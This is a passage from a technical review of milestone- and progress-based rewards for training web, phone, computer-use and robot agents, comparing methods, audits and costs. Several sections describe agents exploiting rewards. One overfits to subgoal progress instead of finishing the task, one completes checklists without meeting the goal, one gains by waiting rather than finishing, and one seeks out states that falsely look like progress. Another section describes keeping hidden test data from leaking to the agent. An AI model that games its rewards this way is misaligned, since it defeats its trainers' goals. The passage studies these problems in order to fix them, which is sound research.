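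The robot figures come from a study in which 12 annotators each labelled 100 recordings. Reviewers accepted 76% of the numerical scores without revision, compared with 90% of the labels that combined subtasks with the quality of the robot's actions. People seem to find it easier to mark when something happened than to say how far along a robot is. Subtask boundaries alone were the quickest to mark and had the highest acceptance rate, 96%, but they don't record setbacks within a subtask.

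Labelling video takes more work with every recorded run, unless a model learns to do it, whereas a scoring program takes a lot of work to write and test but can then grade any number of runs of its task. Scoring programs therefore suit reinforcement learning, which needs many runs, but reinforcement learning also needs many tasks. Hou and colleagues trained on 3,200 software tasks, while the human-designed tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the first *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* and *AgentWorld* add up to 254. Even at one hour per task, writing and testing checkpoints for 3,200 tasks would take 3,200 hours.

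For this reason, Li and colleagues automated much of the construction of their follow-up benchmark. They run a working scientific or engineering program on a range of inputs and show the agent six examples of the program's behaviour. The agent must then write a program that reproduces that behaviour, including on three hidden cases. One six-stage scale converts the test results into partial credit for every task of this kind, so nobody has to invent new subtasks for each one. This method produced 30 of the 31 new tasks, on which the average score was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 without it.

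The method also covers different routes to a solution well, since any program with the right behaviour can pass. But it only works where a reference program already exists and its output defines success, so it would not help with a task like negotiating a meeting time by email.

### Which checkpoints have trained an agent

Yuan and colleagues state that they designed their checkpoints for measurement, not as training rewards. *AgentWorld* and both versions of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* also use theirs to evaluate existing models, and AgentHorizon evaluates judges. These projects show what human checkpoints can cover, but not what an agent learns from them. Zheng and colleagues did train phone agents on human-written milestones, to compare them with ADMIRE's own milestones.

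Cao and colleagues used their human labels to train the progress model, whose estimates then guided the robot's policy. In one experiment on two assembly tasks, they trained the policy to give more weight to imitating recorded actions that increased the estimated progress. It succeeded in 58% of trials on each task, compared with 42% when it imitated all actions equally. With 12 trials per task, that is seven successes against five, so the difference could easily be chance. In a second round, which started from the better policy, weighting again had the higher success rate, at 75% against 50% on one task and 67% against 42% on the other.

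The progress model was trained first on 200 mostly short tasks, then on 100 labelled recordings of each task in these experiments. Each recording lasts roughly three to five minutes. At 1.5 minutes of labelling per minute of video, labelling takes about 7.5 to 12.5 hours per task, not counting any review.

The benchmark checkpoints could also serve as rewards. The simplest way would be to add a fraction of the final checkpoint score to the outcome reward, as Hu and colleagues do with their own scoring program. Methods such as BEACON reward the actions leading up to each milestone, so the scoring program would have to run repeatedly during the task to detect when the agent reached one. When Li and colleagues ran theirs every 30 minutes, they had to keep the grader separate from the agent and delete the grader's logs before the agent resumed, because hidden test data could otherwise leak into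 the run.

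## Audits of milestones written by language models

A language model can draft the milestones for each task in a single call, which saves people most of the hours they would spend writing them, but somebody still has to check whether the milestones are good. Some audits compare the milestones a run completed with how the run ended, and others have people reread the labels. The agents in these studies are mostly small, although the models that write and check their milestones are often much larger.

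### From an instruction to a reward

Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the instruction, the starting page and a few worked examples to plan subgoals for MiRA, Google DeepMind's web agent. Wang and colleagues shuffle the examples so that the model attends to the meaning of the task instead of copying a fixed pattern. In the prompt they publish, they ask for exactly four subgoals. For the instruction "Tell me the grand total of invoice 000000002", the subgoals are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total.

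This method can produce a list of four subgoals for every task, but four suits some tasks better than others. For example, one instruction asks the agent to like all of a user's posts in a forum. The third subgoal is to like the first post, and the fourth is to like all the others, which may be most of the work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also serves as the detector. It goes through a run step by step and marks which subgoals the agent has completed. Wang and colleagues turn these marks into a progress label for every step. If the list has *K* subgoals, and the run completes its *j*th at step *t*ⱼ and the next one at step *t*ⱼ₊₁, then the label at a step *t* between them is:

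progress = [*j* + (*t* − *t*ⱼ) ÷ (*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ)] ÷ *K*

Progress depends on how many subgoals the run has completed, in any order. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a successful run has three subgoals and completes the first two at steps 2 and 4. The detector marks the third as complete at step 6, but the run continues until step 9 while the agent scrolls, checks its work and exits. They therefore move the third subgoal's completion to step 9, so that the progress labels keep rising until the run ends.

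A second network, called the potential critic, learns to predict these labels from the instruction, the agent's past actions and the current page. Each step earns 0.3 times the increase in predicted progress. The last column below shows what the rewards would be if the critic reproduced the labels exactly.

| Step | Progress label | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 (first subgoal) | 0.33 | 0.05 |
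| 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 (second subgoal) | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 6 (detector marks the third) | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 9 (run ends) | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The rewards add up to 0.3, which the agent keeps at the end, unlike in strict potential-based shaping.

Wang and colleagues train the critic only on successful runs, so that it learns what progress towards completing a task looks like. For the first round of this training, they also discard runs of 15 steps or more and runs that repeat the same action more than five times. This filter removes aimless wandering but also slow, valid routes. The reward can therefore leave out a route because the subgoals don't describe it, or because earlier agents rarely completed it quickly. However, the critic's input is pages and actions, not the checklist, so it may recognise progress on a route that skips a subgoal.

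The MiRA agent doesn't receive the checklist either, only the instruction, its past actions and the current page. *VSC-RL* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a predecessor, trained a subgoal-conditioned agent, which receives a subgoal as part of its input. A bad subgoal could therefore mislead such an agent in use as well as in training. Wang and colleagues argue that early methods of this kind struggled to balance completing subgoals against reaching the final goal.

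### Whether a finished checklist means a finished task

To audit the subgoals, Wang and colleagues treated "completed every subgoal" as a prediction that the run had succeeded. Two measures describe how good such a prediction is:

precision = successful runs that completed every subgoal ÷ all runs that completed every subgoal

recall = successful runs that completed every subgoal ÷ all successful runs

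Precision was 0.79 and recall was 0.60. The smallest counts that fit both figures are 63 successful runs, 38 of which completed every subgoal, and 10 failed runs that also completed every subgoal. If those were the actual counts, the recall would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way from sampling alone.

A precision of 0.79 means that about a fifth of the runs with a finished checklist had failed. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. In its system, a language model picks milestones out of a finished run and a second model checks each one against screenshots. One task was to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in Markor. The first model chose four milestones, and the second model passed them all: launching Markor, opening the note, placing the cursor at the start and inserting the text.

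However, the agent had typed a lowercase "w" and had not saved the file. The milestone for the text contained the same lowercase "w", which the model had apparently copied from the run it was supposed to check. No milestone mentioned saving. A third model, which looks for gaps in the evidence, found both problems. A planner that writes its list before the run, as MiRA's does, can't copy the agent's mistakes, although it can still leave out a requirement.

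Wang and colleagues also tested whether partial completion distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three successful runs completed 100%, 100% and 75% of their subgoals, and three failed runs completed 100%, 50% and 25%. Of the nine pairs, the successful run scores higher in six, ties in two and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

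The AUROC for MiRA's subgoals was 0.84, and the share of runs that succeeded rose with each additional subgoal completed. The fraction completed is therefore a fairly good guide to which runs came closest to succeeding, which an outcome reward doesn't show when every run fails.

AUROC compares successful runs only with failed ones, so a high value doesn't show that different routes to success score equally. Suppose half of the successful runs complete all four subgoals, the other half take a valid shortcut that skips one, and no failed run completes more than two. The AUROC is 1. But a reward equal to the fraction of subgoals completed would give the shortcut 0.75 and the planned route 1, and an agent trained on that reward would learn to avoid the shortcut.

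### Successful runs that missed a subgoal

The recall is more informative about routes. About 40% of successful runs missed at least one subgoal, which Wang and colleagues attribute to valid alternative routes.

Their own examples show how it could happen. For the task of liking a user's forum posts, the first two subgoals are to go to the forum and search it for that user's posts. But in an illustration of the agent's input and output, the agent works on the same task from the user's profile. It opens the list of submissions, scrolls down and clicks the upvote button. An agent could finish the task this way without opening the forum's own page.

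A question about recent Xbox controllers, listed under the shopping site, has a more restrictive plan. The first subgoal is to search Wikipedia, and the next two are to find the right page and section there. An agent that found the answer in the shopping site's listings would miss all three.

Recall differs from route coverage because it counts runs, so a route the agent takes often affects recall more than one it rarely takes. If a task has two valid routes and the list describes one of them, route coverage is 50%, but recall is 90% if the agent takes the described route in 90% of its successful runs.

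The audited runs came from a Gemma 3 12B agent that had already trained with MiRA. Training on the subgoals probably made the planned routes more common, so recall might have been lower for an agent without that training. Wang and colleagues also revised the prompt repeatedly and used this validation process to pick the best version, so the published figures may partly reflect that selection.

Detector errors have the opposite effect. If Gemini fails to detect a subgoal that the agent completed, a run that followed the plan exactly still counts as having missed one. The 40% therefore includes both alternative routes and detector errors, and someone would have to reread the runs to separate them.

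*OS-Themis* shows how low recall can fall when milestone lists are longer and stricter. Li and colleagues tested their system on 1,409 runs from phones, computers and websites, about half of them successful. The model that selects milestones chose 9,918 of the 27,882 steps, or about 36%. Runs had a mean of 7.04 milestones and a median of 6.

They define a milestone as a necessary intermediate state. Yet when they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone, recall was 5% (about 35 of the 700 successful runs) and precision was 89.7%. When a final model instead used all the evidence to classify each run, recall rose to 82.3% and precision to 92.8%.

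List length explains some of the difference from MiRA. If successful runs pass each milestone independently with probability *q*, they pass all *K* milestones with probability *q*ᴷ. A recall of 0.60 with four subgoals implies a *q* of about 0.88. With the same *q*, a list of seven would have a recall of 0.41. A recall of 0.05 would require a *q* of about 0.65.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how *OS-Themis* defines its milestones. Each one belongs to a particular step and is judged by whether that step had its intended effect. If the agent taps the wrong button and succeeds on the next try, the first tap can count as a failed milestone. The prompt also tells the model to select more steps when in doubt. The 5% still means that a model's judgment that a step was necessary is weak evidence that the milestone is a landmark, but it doesn't mean that 95% of successful runs took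 unexpected routes.

Li and colleagues use the milestones only as evidence for a yes-or-no outcome reward, so a successful run that fails some milestones still gets the full reward if the final model accepts it. With this reward, a phone agent with 4 billion parameters improved from 45.3% to 51.3% on AndroidWorld. They leave rewards for individual milestones to future work.

### People rereading the labels

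People can tell whether a mistake came from the milestone list or the detector by rereading the runs, but not by comparing milestones with outcomes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of rereading to audit the labels behind their method, DARS, in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

In DARS, a language model reads each finished run and marks which milestones each step achieved, broke or repaired. The milestones form a graph in which some depend on others. The model writes more of the milestone list in WebShop than in ALFWorld. In WebShop, it breaks the shopping request into a product type, attributes, options and a price limit. In ALFWorld, the prompt fixes the types of milestone in advance (find the object, pick it up, heat, cool or clean it if required, and put it in the right place), and the model applies them to the objects in the task.

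Progress is the average value of all the milestones. One that the agent hasn't achieved, or has broken, is worth 0. An achieved milestone is worth 1, unless it depends on a broken one, in which case it is worth:

e^(−λ*d*)

Here *d* is the number of links to the nearest broken milestone it depends on, and λ is usually 1. Suppose the request is for a lotion of a certain size and scent, below a certain price. Size and scent depend on the product type, but price doesn't. When the agent has met all four requirements, progress is 1. If it then selects body wash, the product type falls to 0, size and scent fall to 0.37 each, and price stays at 1, so progress drops to 0.43. The agent loses 0.57 in reward and gets it back by selecting the lotion again. Chen and colleagues limited the reward or penalty for a single step to 0.3 in most of their training runs.

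Six reviewers, working independently, reread the labels of 54 ALFWorld runs. They found 34 correct (63%), 12 with a minor error (22%) and 8 with a major one (15%). A typical minor error was to credit an achievement one step too early or too late. Major errors included crediting the agent for seeing an object but not for picking it up later, and giving too much credit to a failed run. The agent also cleaned, heated or placed the wrong object about 15 times, and no reviewer found a label that gave it credit for doing so.

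Chen and colleagues chose the 54 runs for their known difficulties. Thirty-two involved two objects or required heating, cooling or cleaning, and in six the program couldn't parse the model's output. The error rate on ordinary runs is presumably lower. The sample is also small, so the rate of major errors on similar runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. Because the ALFWorld prompt already fixed the types of milestone, the audit mainly tests the detector and doesn't show how well a model chooses milestones from scratch.

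For a larger and less selective test, they had the model label 1,000 failed runs twice. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.84 for achieved milestones, 0.68 for broken ones and 0.59 for repairs, so credit for recovering from an error is the noisiest part of the reward. These figures measure the labels' consistency rather than their accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

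Some errors were systematic, which made them easier to fix. The first ALFWorld prompt had no instruction to count objects. When Chen and colleagues replayed 123 recorded runs, none of the 48 runs on tasks with several objects had a separate set of milestones for each object. An agent given the task "put two pillows on the sofa" could therefore complete the whole list with one pillow. Among the failed runs, 12% received at least 99% of full progress. The revised prompt required one set per object and a check that it was the right object. All 48 runs then had separate sets, and the share of failed runs with nearly full progress fell to 2%.

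A planner that makes the same mistake on every task of a certain kind can distort much of the training data, but once somebody notices the mistake, one change to the prompt may correct it everywhere. Human annotators' mistakes are probably less uniform, so they would do less damage overall but take longer to fix.

The layout of the record also affected the labels. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, 39.6% of credited events appeared one step late, because the record given to the model showed the result of an action only at the start of the next step. Placing each result next to the action that caused it reduced this to 0.7%. In *OS-Themis*, precision and recall depended on how specific the milestones were. When each milestone had a concrete description of what the screen should show, precision was 92.8% and recall was 82.3%. Without the descriptions, the checking model accepted milestones more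 readily, and precision fell to 84.6% while recall rose to 90.0%.

### What the milestones added to training

Wang and colleagues tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a forum, a shop and a code-hosting service. All the versions of Gemma 3 12B below started from the same supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate recorded runs. DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement learning methods for agents, and neither uses subgoals.

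| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.9% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

MiRA completed about 13 more tasks than WebRL. Its lead was largest on the code-hosting site (56.7% against 43.3%) and the shop's administration pages (54.3% against 40.0%), where tasks often follow a set procedure. On map tasks, both methods scored 30.8%.

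Wang and colleagues tested what the progress reward contributed by removing only the potential critic. Success levelled off at about 35%, so the reward appears to add about 8 percentage points. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of the subgoals, because the researchers didn't try the method with different subgoals or with a progress measure that doesn't use subgoals.

The simplest such measure would be the number of steps taken divided by the length of the run. In the nine-step example, step 4 would be labeled 0.44 instead of 0.67. A critic trained on those labels would still learn to tell the early stages of successful runs from the late ones, and the agent would still earn a reward for moving forward. If these labels worked nearly as well as the ones based on Gemini's subgoals, most of the benefit would come from having any dense signal based on successful runs. If they worked much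 worse, the benefit would come mainly from Gemini's choice of subgoals.

Another of their experiments shows that the reward can do harm. They varied its weight, which is 0.3 in the main method, and measured success on a validation set.

| Weight of the progress reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

At 0.5 and above, the agent did worse than with no progress reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to subgoal progress at the expense of finishing the task. That is plausible, since a fifth of the completed checklists in their audit came from failed runs.

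The agent also got stuck partway less often, in about 21% of runs, compared with 33% after supervised fine-tuning alone. However, it stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31% of runs. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all their trained agents and partly blame the model that judges success during training. That model often accepts a run that reaches the right page without checking the details of the answer.

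DARS also improved results, despite its labelling errors. Chen and colleagues compared it with GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different runs. In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 96.9% with DARS and 86.9% with GiGPO after the same amount of training. A 7-billion-parameter agent reached 98.6% with DARS and 98.1% with GiGPO, which left little room for improvement. Each result comes from a single training run.

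In a WebShop comparison of milestone order, they replaced the graph of requirements with a single chain that followed the order of events in the run, and success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In a chain, an early mistake reduces the value of everything after it, including unrelated requirements. Putting independent requirements in a fixed order can therefore lower success even when the requirements themselves are right.

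Correct milestones can still distract an agent from the goal. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search engine, and had a language model break each question down into the facts needed to answer it. When they rewarded progress through these facts but left out the extra terms that encourage the agent to commit to an answer, the agent eventually searched over and over without giving one. With those terms included, it answered 41.6% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO.

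### Model calls instead of human hours

A planner writes one list of milestones per task, but a detector has to examine every run, so most of the work in using model-written milestones is checking whether runs reach them.

| Method | Work done by the language model | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| MiRA, planning | Writes the subgoals | One call per task |
| MiRA, checking | Marks completed subgoals | Every step of a run |
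| DARS | Labels a finished run | One call per run |
| *OS-Themis* | Selects and checks milestones, reviews the evidence and judges the run | 14.1 calls per run on average |

This rough comparison with human labour combines figures from different studies. Planning 3,200 tasks takes 3,200 calls. The median DARS labelling call took 23 seconds in one test. If planning calls took about as long, they would take about 20 hours in sequence and far less in parallel. People would need 3,200 hours at one hour per task.

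If the agent attempts each task eight times, the resulting 25,600 runs would need up to 25,600 calls with DARS and about 361,000 with *OS-Themis*. An average *OS-Themis* evaluation reads about 165,000 tokens (pieces of text or image) and takes 118 seconds, so evaluating all the runs would take 4.2 billion tokens and 836 hours of processing. These totals grow with every further pass through the tasks, unlike the work of writing a scoring program by hand.

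These hours are machine time, and training doesn't have to wait for most of them. Li and colleagues evaluate each run while the agent is still working on others. With 64 environments running in parallel, collecting a batch of runs took about 3,420 seconds, so a 118-second evaluation added very little delay.

Researchers have also found ways to make fewer or cheaper calls. In ALFWorld, Chen and colleagues had the model label only the failed runs of their 1.5-billion-parameter agent. Calls per training step fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 23,498 sets of labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the larger model they had been using. The smaller model's step-by-step credit had a correlation of 0.81 with the larger model's, compared with 0.86 between two passes by the larger model. Agents trained with the two labellers peaked at 92.2% and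 89.1% respectively, a difference within the noise of the evaluation.

MIRA, the unrelated method by Nourzad and Joe-Wong, limits calls to the language model by letting the training program reuse stored subgoals.

All of this still requires some human work. Wang and colleagues supplied the worked examples, refined the prompt and drew training tasks from a pool of 1,573 that people had selected. Chen and colleagues needed six reviewers to check 54 runs. But this work grows mainly with the number of environments and kinds of error rather than the number of tasks.

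## Experiments with milestones extracted from expert demonstrations

A recording of an expert, unlike a planner's list, shows a method that worked. Most of the states in it are unimportant, though, so a program has to pick out the few worth rewarding. Most experiments on this use robot arms, usually simulated.

### Sudden changes in a measurement

In *MaMiC*, Tomar, Sathuluri and Ravindran (2019) looked for moments when a robot's situation changes abruptly. Their simulated arm pushes a block, slides a puck or lifts an object to a target. At each moment of an expert run, a program computes the squared distance still to cover and how fast it is changing. The program uses the states where that rate jumps most as subgoals.

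Suppose the squared distance goes 100, 99, 98, 90, 80. It falls by 1, 1, 8 and 10, so the ratios of each fall to the one before it are 1, 8 and 1.25. The peak of 8 marks the point where the distance starts to fall quickly. In the pushing task, the peaks appeared near the block, where the arm starts to move it.

A small network then learns to predict the subgoal from the starting position. Tomar and colleagues trained it on 1,000 expert runs, though about 200 gave nearly the same accuracy. The agent first practises reaching the subgoal, then continues from there to the target. The practice goals gradually get harder.

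In the most demanding task, the arm had to carry an object through a marked spot before the target became active. The peaks fell near that spot, and the agent learned the task. Two other agents could not learn it. One used hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed run by treating a state it reached as the goal, and the other had the graded practice goals but no subgoal. In two easier tasks, where the arm started far from the table, both *MaMiC* and hindsight replay learned useful behaviour, but *MaMiC* was faster and steadier. Tomar and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without final success rates.

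The marked spot was a landmark by design, and pushing a block requires touching it. But a peak alone shows only that something changed. If an expert put the object down halfway to adjust the grip, the distance would stop falling and then start falling again, and the program might mark the optional pause as a subgoal.

### Dividing expert videos into stages

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a model that processes both images and text to find the stages. Their method, STDR, has four steps:

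1. The model, Qwen3, receives the task description and evenly spaced frames from an expert video. It returns the first and last frame of each stage, and the stages must cover the whole video in order.
2. A program compares the results for several videos and sets the number of stages, *K*, to the typical count.
3. A network learns from these labels to recognise the current stage, *k*, from the last few frames. The stages are numbered from 0 to *K* − 1.
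4. A second network learns to estimate progress within the stage, *p*, from 0 to 1.

Until the agent succeeds, each step earns:

reward = (*k* + *p*) ÷ *K*

Halfway through the third of four stages, *k* is 2 and *p* is 0.5, so the reward is 0.625, compared with 1 for success. The method runs Qwen3 only before training, so it avoids the repeated model calls that MiRA and DARS need.

The agent earns this reward at every step, even if it stands still. This does no harm if the run continues after success, because the agent keeps earning 1 per step after finishing. If success ended the run, the agent could earn more by waiting than by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting forever at a reward of 0.9 is worth 18, while finishing immediately is worth 1. Rewarding only increases in progress, as MiRA does, removes this incentive.

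Yang and colleagues tested STDR on 14 simulated tasks, with 30 expert demonstrations for each. They report final success rates for three of the tasks, based on 50 attempts by the best saved version of each agent.

| Training method | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Dense reward written by people | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Diffusion Policy, which imitates the same demonstrations | 12.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
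| LIV, which rewards similarity to the goal | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| VIP, which also rewards similarity to the goal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome reward only | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

STDR also outperformed LIV and VIP on the other 11 tasks. The human-written reward was far better for picking up a cube, but it uses exact positions from the simulator, while STDR works from images. The STDR agents trained in the simulator, while Diffusion Policy learned only from the recordings, which partly explains the gap between STDR and imitation.

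### Unfamiliar states and false progress

A reward network trained only on expert videos may give high scores to states unlike any in them, and the agent can then learn to seek out those states. STDR has two checks for this. The first uses a network that reconstructs the recent frames, and does so poorly when they don't resemble the expert's. If the error is too large, the program resets the stage to 0.

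The second check measures how far the current view is from the demonstrations. As the distance grows, the program relies less on the progress network and more on the progress recorded for the most similar expert frame. Beyond a fixed distance, it sets *p* to 0. Yang and colleagues also train the progress network on rewound video to stop it from rewarding failures.

Another defence deals with false progress in familiar scenes. *RoboLongR* (2026), a paper on robot rewards, points out that a high progress estimate doesn't mean the robot has met earlier prerequisites. In STDR, a small network must therefore confirm a stable grip before the stage can advance past grasping. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the reward advanced to the next stage too early, and the robot often went to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

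They ran each ablation four times and published the results as learning curves. Without the progress estimate, the agent learned more slowly and less consistently, although it eventually opened a window reliably. Without the stages, final success was lower. No ablation removed the checks for unfamiliar states, so how much those checks help is unknown.

The same checks can also penalise valid routes. If a robot approaches a cube from a side that no expert used, the program may treat the unfamiliar view as a sign of trouble and reset the stage to 0. The robot would still earn the full reward for success, but little or no reward along the way. Stricter checks therefore make the reward harder to exploit but accommodate fewer routes. Yang and colleagues add that STDR is less suitable for tasks whose stages can be completed in different orders.

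### Labelling the steps of a computer-use run

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label milestones in 300 runs of computer-use agents, working from a written record of each run. They instructed the model to choose steps that show meaningful progress and can be confirmed from the text, and to keep milestones at least three steps apart. For a short run, it could label only the final step.

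GPT-5.2 labels each run five times. A step counts as a milestone if GPT-5.2 selects it at least three times and as an ordinary step if it never does. Steps selected once or twice are discarded. A classifier with 149 million parameters then learns to detect milestones from the task description, the current step and up to five earlier steps.

AI agents, not experts, produced these runs, and the milestones trigger checks by a larger model instead of earning rewards. The same procedure could label an expert's recording, but it relies on the agent's written reasoning at each step, so a recording of clicks and keystrokes would need similar written commentary.

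In one example, the agent has to copy results from a spreadsheet into the "Main Results" section of a report. The labelled milestone is reaching that section. According to the accompanying explanation, the agent must do this before opening the spreadsheet. The milestone is sensible, but the agent could equally well copy the results first and find the section afterwards.

The classifier agreed with the labels on 94.1% of steps, with a precision of 59.4% and a recall of 64.9%. These figures imply that only about 7% of the steps were milestones, so a classifier that never reported a milestone would have agreed with the labels on about 93% of steps. If this classifier controlled rewards, about four in ten milestone rewards would go to the wrong steps. Even a separate labelling run by GPT-5.2 reached only 77% precision and 77% recall.

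Wei and colleagues tested the complete system on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On its own, EvoCUA, an agent with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 43.3% of tasks. It reached 58.2% when the milestone checks and a separate detector for stuck runs could trigger a switch to a larger model, Kimi K2.5. Kimi alone scored 60.1%, at about two and a half times the cost. Checks at fixed intervals gave 55.1%, but that version also lacked the stuck detector, so the difference doesn't show how much the choice of milestones helped. No agent in this experiment learned from the milestones.

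### A reusable reward within human-written stages

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), an earlier method, splits the work between people and a learning program. People specify the stages and write a true-or-false test for each one except the last, which uses the simulator's own success test. For opening a cabinet door, the human-written tests check whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough.

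The program learns the reward within each stage. For stage *k*, a network learns to tell runs that went beyond the stage from runs that didn't. A step in that stage earns:

reward = *k* + ⅓ × tanh(network output)

The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so the reward is between 0.67 and 1.33 for a step in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 for a step in stage 2. A step in a later stage therefore always receives a higher reward than a step in an earlier one.

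Mu and colleagues then reused the rewards to train new agents on new objects. They learned a reward for picking up and placing 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600 others. They also reused a reward learned with 10 taps on 50 others, and one learned with 4 cabinet doors on 6 others. In all three groups, the learned reward outperformed a reward equal to the stage number alone. For placing objects and turning taps, it did about as well as a reward written by people.

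The number of stages mattered more than their exact boundaries. On the placing tasks, agents learned more slowly with two stages than with three, and a reward with only one stage failed to train new agents. Loosening the test for "placed" from 2.5 centimetres to 10 made little difference.

Expert demonstrations are optional in *DrS*. Mu and colleagues used 100 or 200 demonstrations for each group of tasks, all from an already trained agent. The method adds the new agent's successful runs to these demonstrations, so a new way of completing a stage becomes an example of progress. However, the list of stages stays fixed, and some routes skip a stage. Mu and colleagues excluded cabinets with a single door because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, without grasping the handle.

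To help with such routes, their code counts passing a later test as passing the earlier ones. Once the door is open, the robot gets credit for grasping the handle even if it never did. In the note example, this rule would give the searching run 0.75, like the scrolling runs, because reaching the delete dialog would count as having found the note. The rule would be wrong for a step that matters in itself, such as checking a bank account before filing an expense claim.

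### One recorded route or several

In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a phone agent with 4 billion parameters. One was rewarded for any successful run, and the other only for successful runs that also followed a single reference sequence. The first succeeded in 51.6% of 465 test attempts and the second in 41.1%, compared with 38.7% before training. The restriction removed about four-fifths of the improvement from training.

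In one training group, seven of eight runs deleted an alarm, each in three actions. Six used the alarm's edit screen, and one used a long press, as the reference did. With the restriction, the long-press run had an advantage of +2.475, and the other six successful runs had −0.354. Without it, all seven had +0.354. In another group, six successful runs clicked on a text box before typing, while the reference typed directly, so every run in the group received zero reward. This is stricter than most milestone rewards, which still give credit for finishing by another route.

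Following one recording closely makes sense when the order is part of the task. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) introduces ORCA, a method that rewards a robot for matching every frame of a video in order, at any speed. ORCA estimates how well the robot has matched each frame and multiplies the estimates together. Five frames matched at 0.9 each give a product of 0.59, which drops to 0.07 if the robot skips one frame and the estimate for that frame falls to 0.1. On ten robot tasks, ORCA's average return was 0.50 (the expert's is 1), compared with 0.11 for the best method that matched frames individually. But training fails if the video contains even one frame that the robot cannot reproduce.

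The method of Koprulu and colleagues takes the best match over several demonstrations. For each demonstration *j*, a program considers every recorded state that the agent could soon reach. It adds the estimated value of getting to that state, *V*(join), to the value of following the recording from there to the goal, *V*(follow):

Φⱼ(*s*) = the largest value of *V*(join) + *V*(follow) in demonstration *j*

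Φ(*s*) = the largest Φⱼ(*s*) over all demonstrations

Suppose the agent could join demonstration A in 3 steps and follow it for 10, or join demonstration B in 6 steps and follow it for 4. With a discount of 0.95, A scores 0.95³ + 0.95¹⁰ = 1.46 and B scores 0.95⁶ + 0.95⁴ = 1.55, so the potential comes from B. Adding another demonstration can raise a state's potential but never lower it.

In the experiment, a simulated arm pushes a puck into a slot. With one demonstration for each of two starting areas, agents trained on this potential succeeded 95% of the time on average. Agents that only stored the demonstrations in memory succeeded 47% of the time, and direct imitation reached 22% even with 100 demonstrations. The demonstrations took about 100 steps, but agents trained with the full method needed only about 30, so they did not simply copy the recorded behaviour. The two demonstrations began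 in different places, so the experiment doesn't test a choice between two routes from the same start.

*ProgRM* (2025) applies a similar idea to phone agents. It groups successful runs of a task by similarity and extracts a "recipe" from each group, which is the longest sequence of steps that the group's runs share. It then scores a new run against the recipe that the run completes most fully.

For the note task, one run might open Markor, scroll, select the note, delete it and confirm. Another might tap search and type the name instead of scrolling. The runs share four steps, which is 80% of the shorter run. Both score 1 whether the program groups them into one recipe containing only the shared steps or gives each route its own recipe.

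The benefit was small. A 7-billion-parameter agent solved 89 of 150 test tasks in an app of how-to articles with extracted milestones, 88 with a learned outcome reward, and 93 with milestones supplied by the environment. The demonstrations came from language models rather than experts. An agent rewarded for matching recorded actions step by step solved 87, so matching did much less harm here than in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The recorded actions came from many successful runs, which may have included several routes.

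Several demonstrations don't help if they all share the same limitation. In a grid world from *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), the experts always follow two edges of the grid because they can't move diagonally, but the agent can. Only a method that estimates how close unvisited squares are to the goal found the diagonal route, while the other methods stayed on the demonstrated path.

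Two other methods accept a wider range of actions and depend less on what the expert did. *LiteGUI* (2026) compares each action with several acceptable ones and uses the best match. *TIER* (2026), which trains models to combine software tools, uses no reference run and instead rewards properties that a program can check, such as whether each call runs and whether the answer is correct.

### Recording runs or writing checkpoints

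The robot experiments are a poor guide to how much effort demonstrations require from human experts, because Yang and colleagues used scripted runs and an existing dataset, and Koprulu and colleagues used a hand-coded policy. The 12-minute recordings of computer work from Lù and colleagues are a better guide.

At that length, one recording for each of 3,200 tasks would take 640 hours, and 30 recordings per task would take 19,200. Checkpoints would take 3,200 hours at the hour per task assumed earlier, so recordings take less time if each task needs fewer than five. However, one or two recordings may show only a single route. These totals exclude task design, which both approaches need, as well as failed attempts and reviews.

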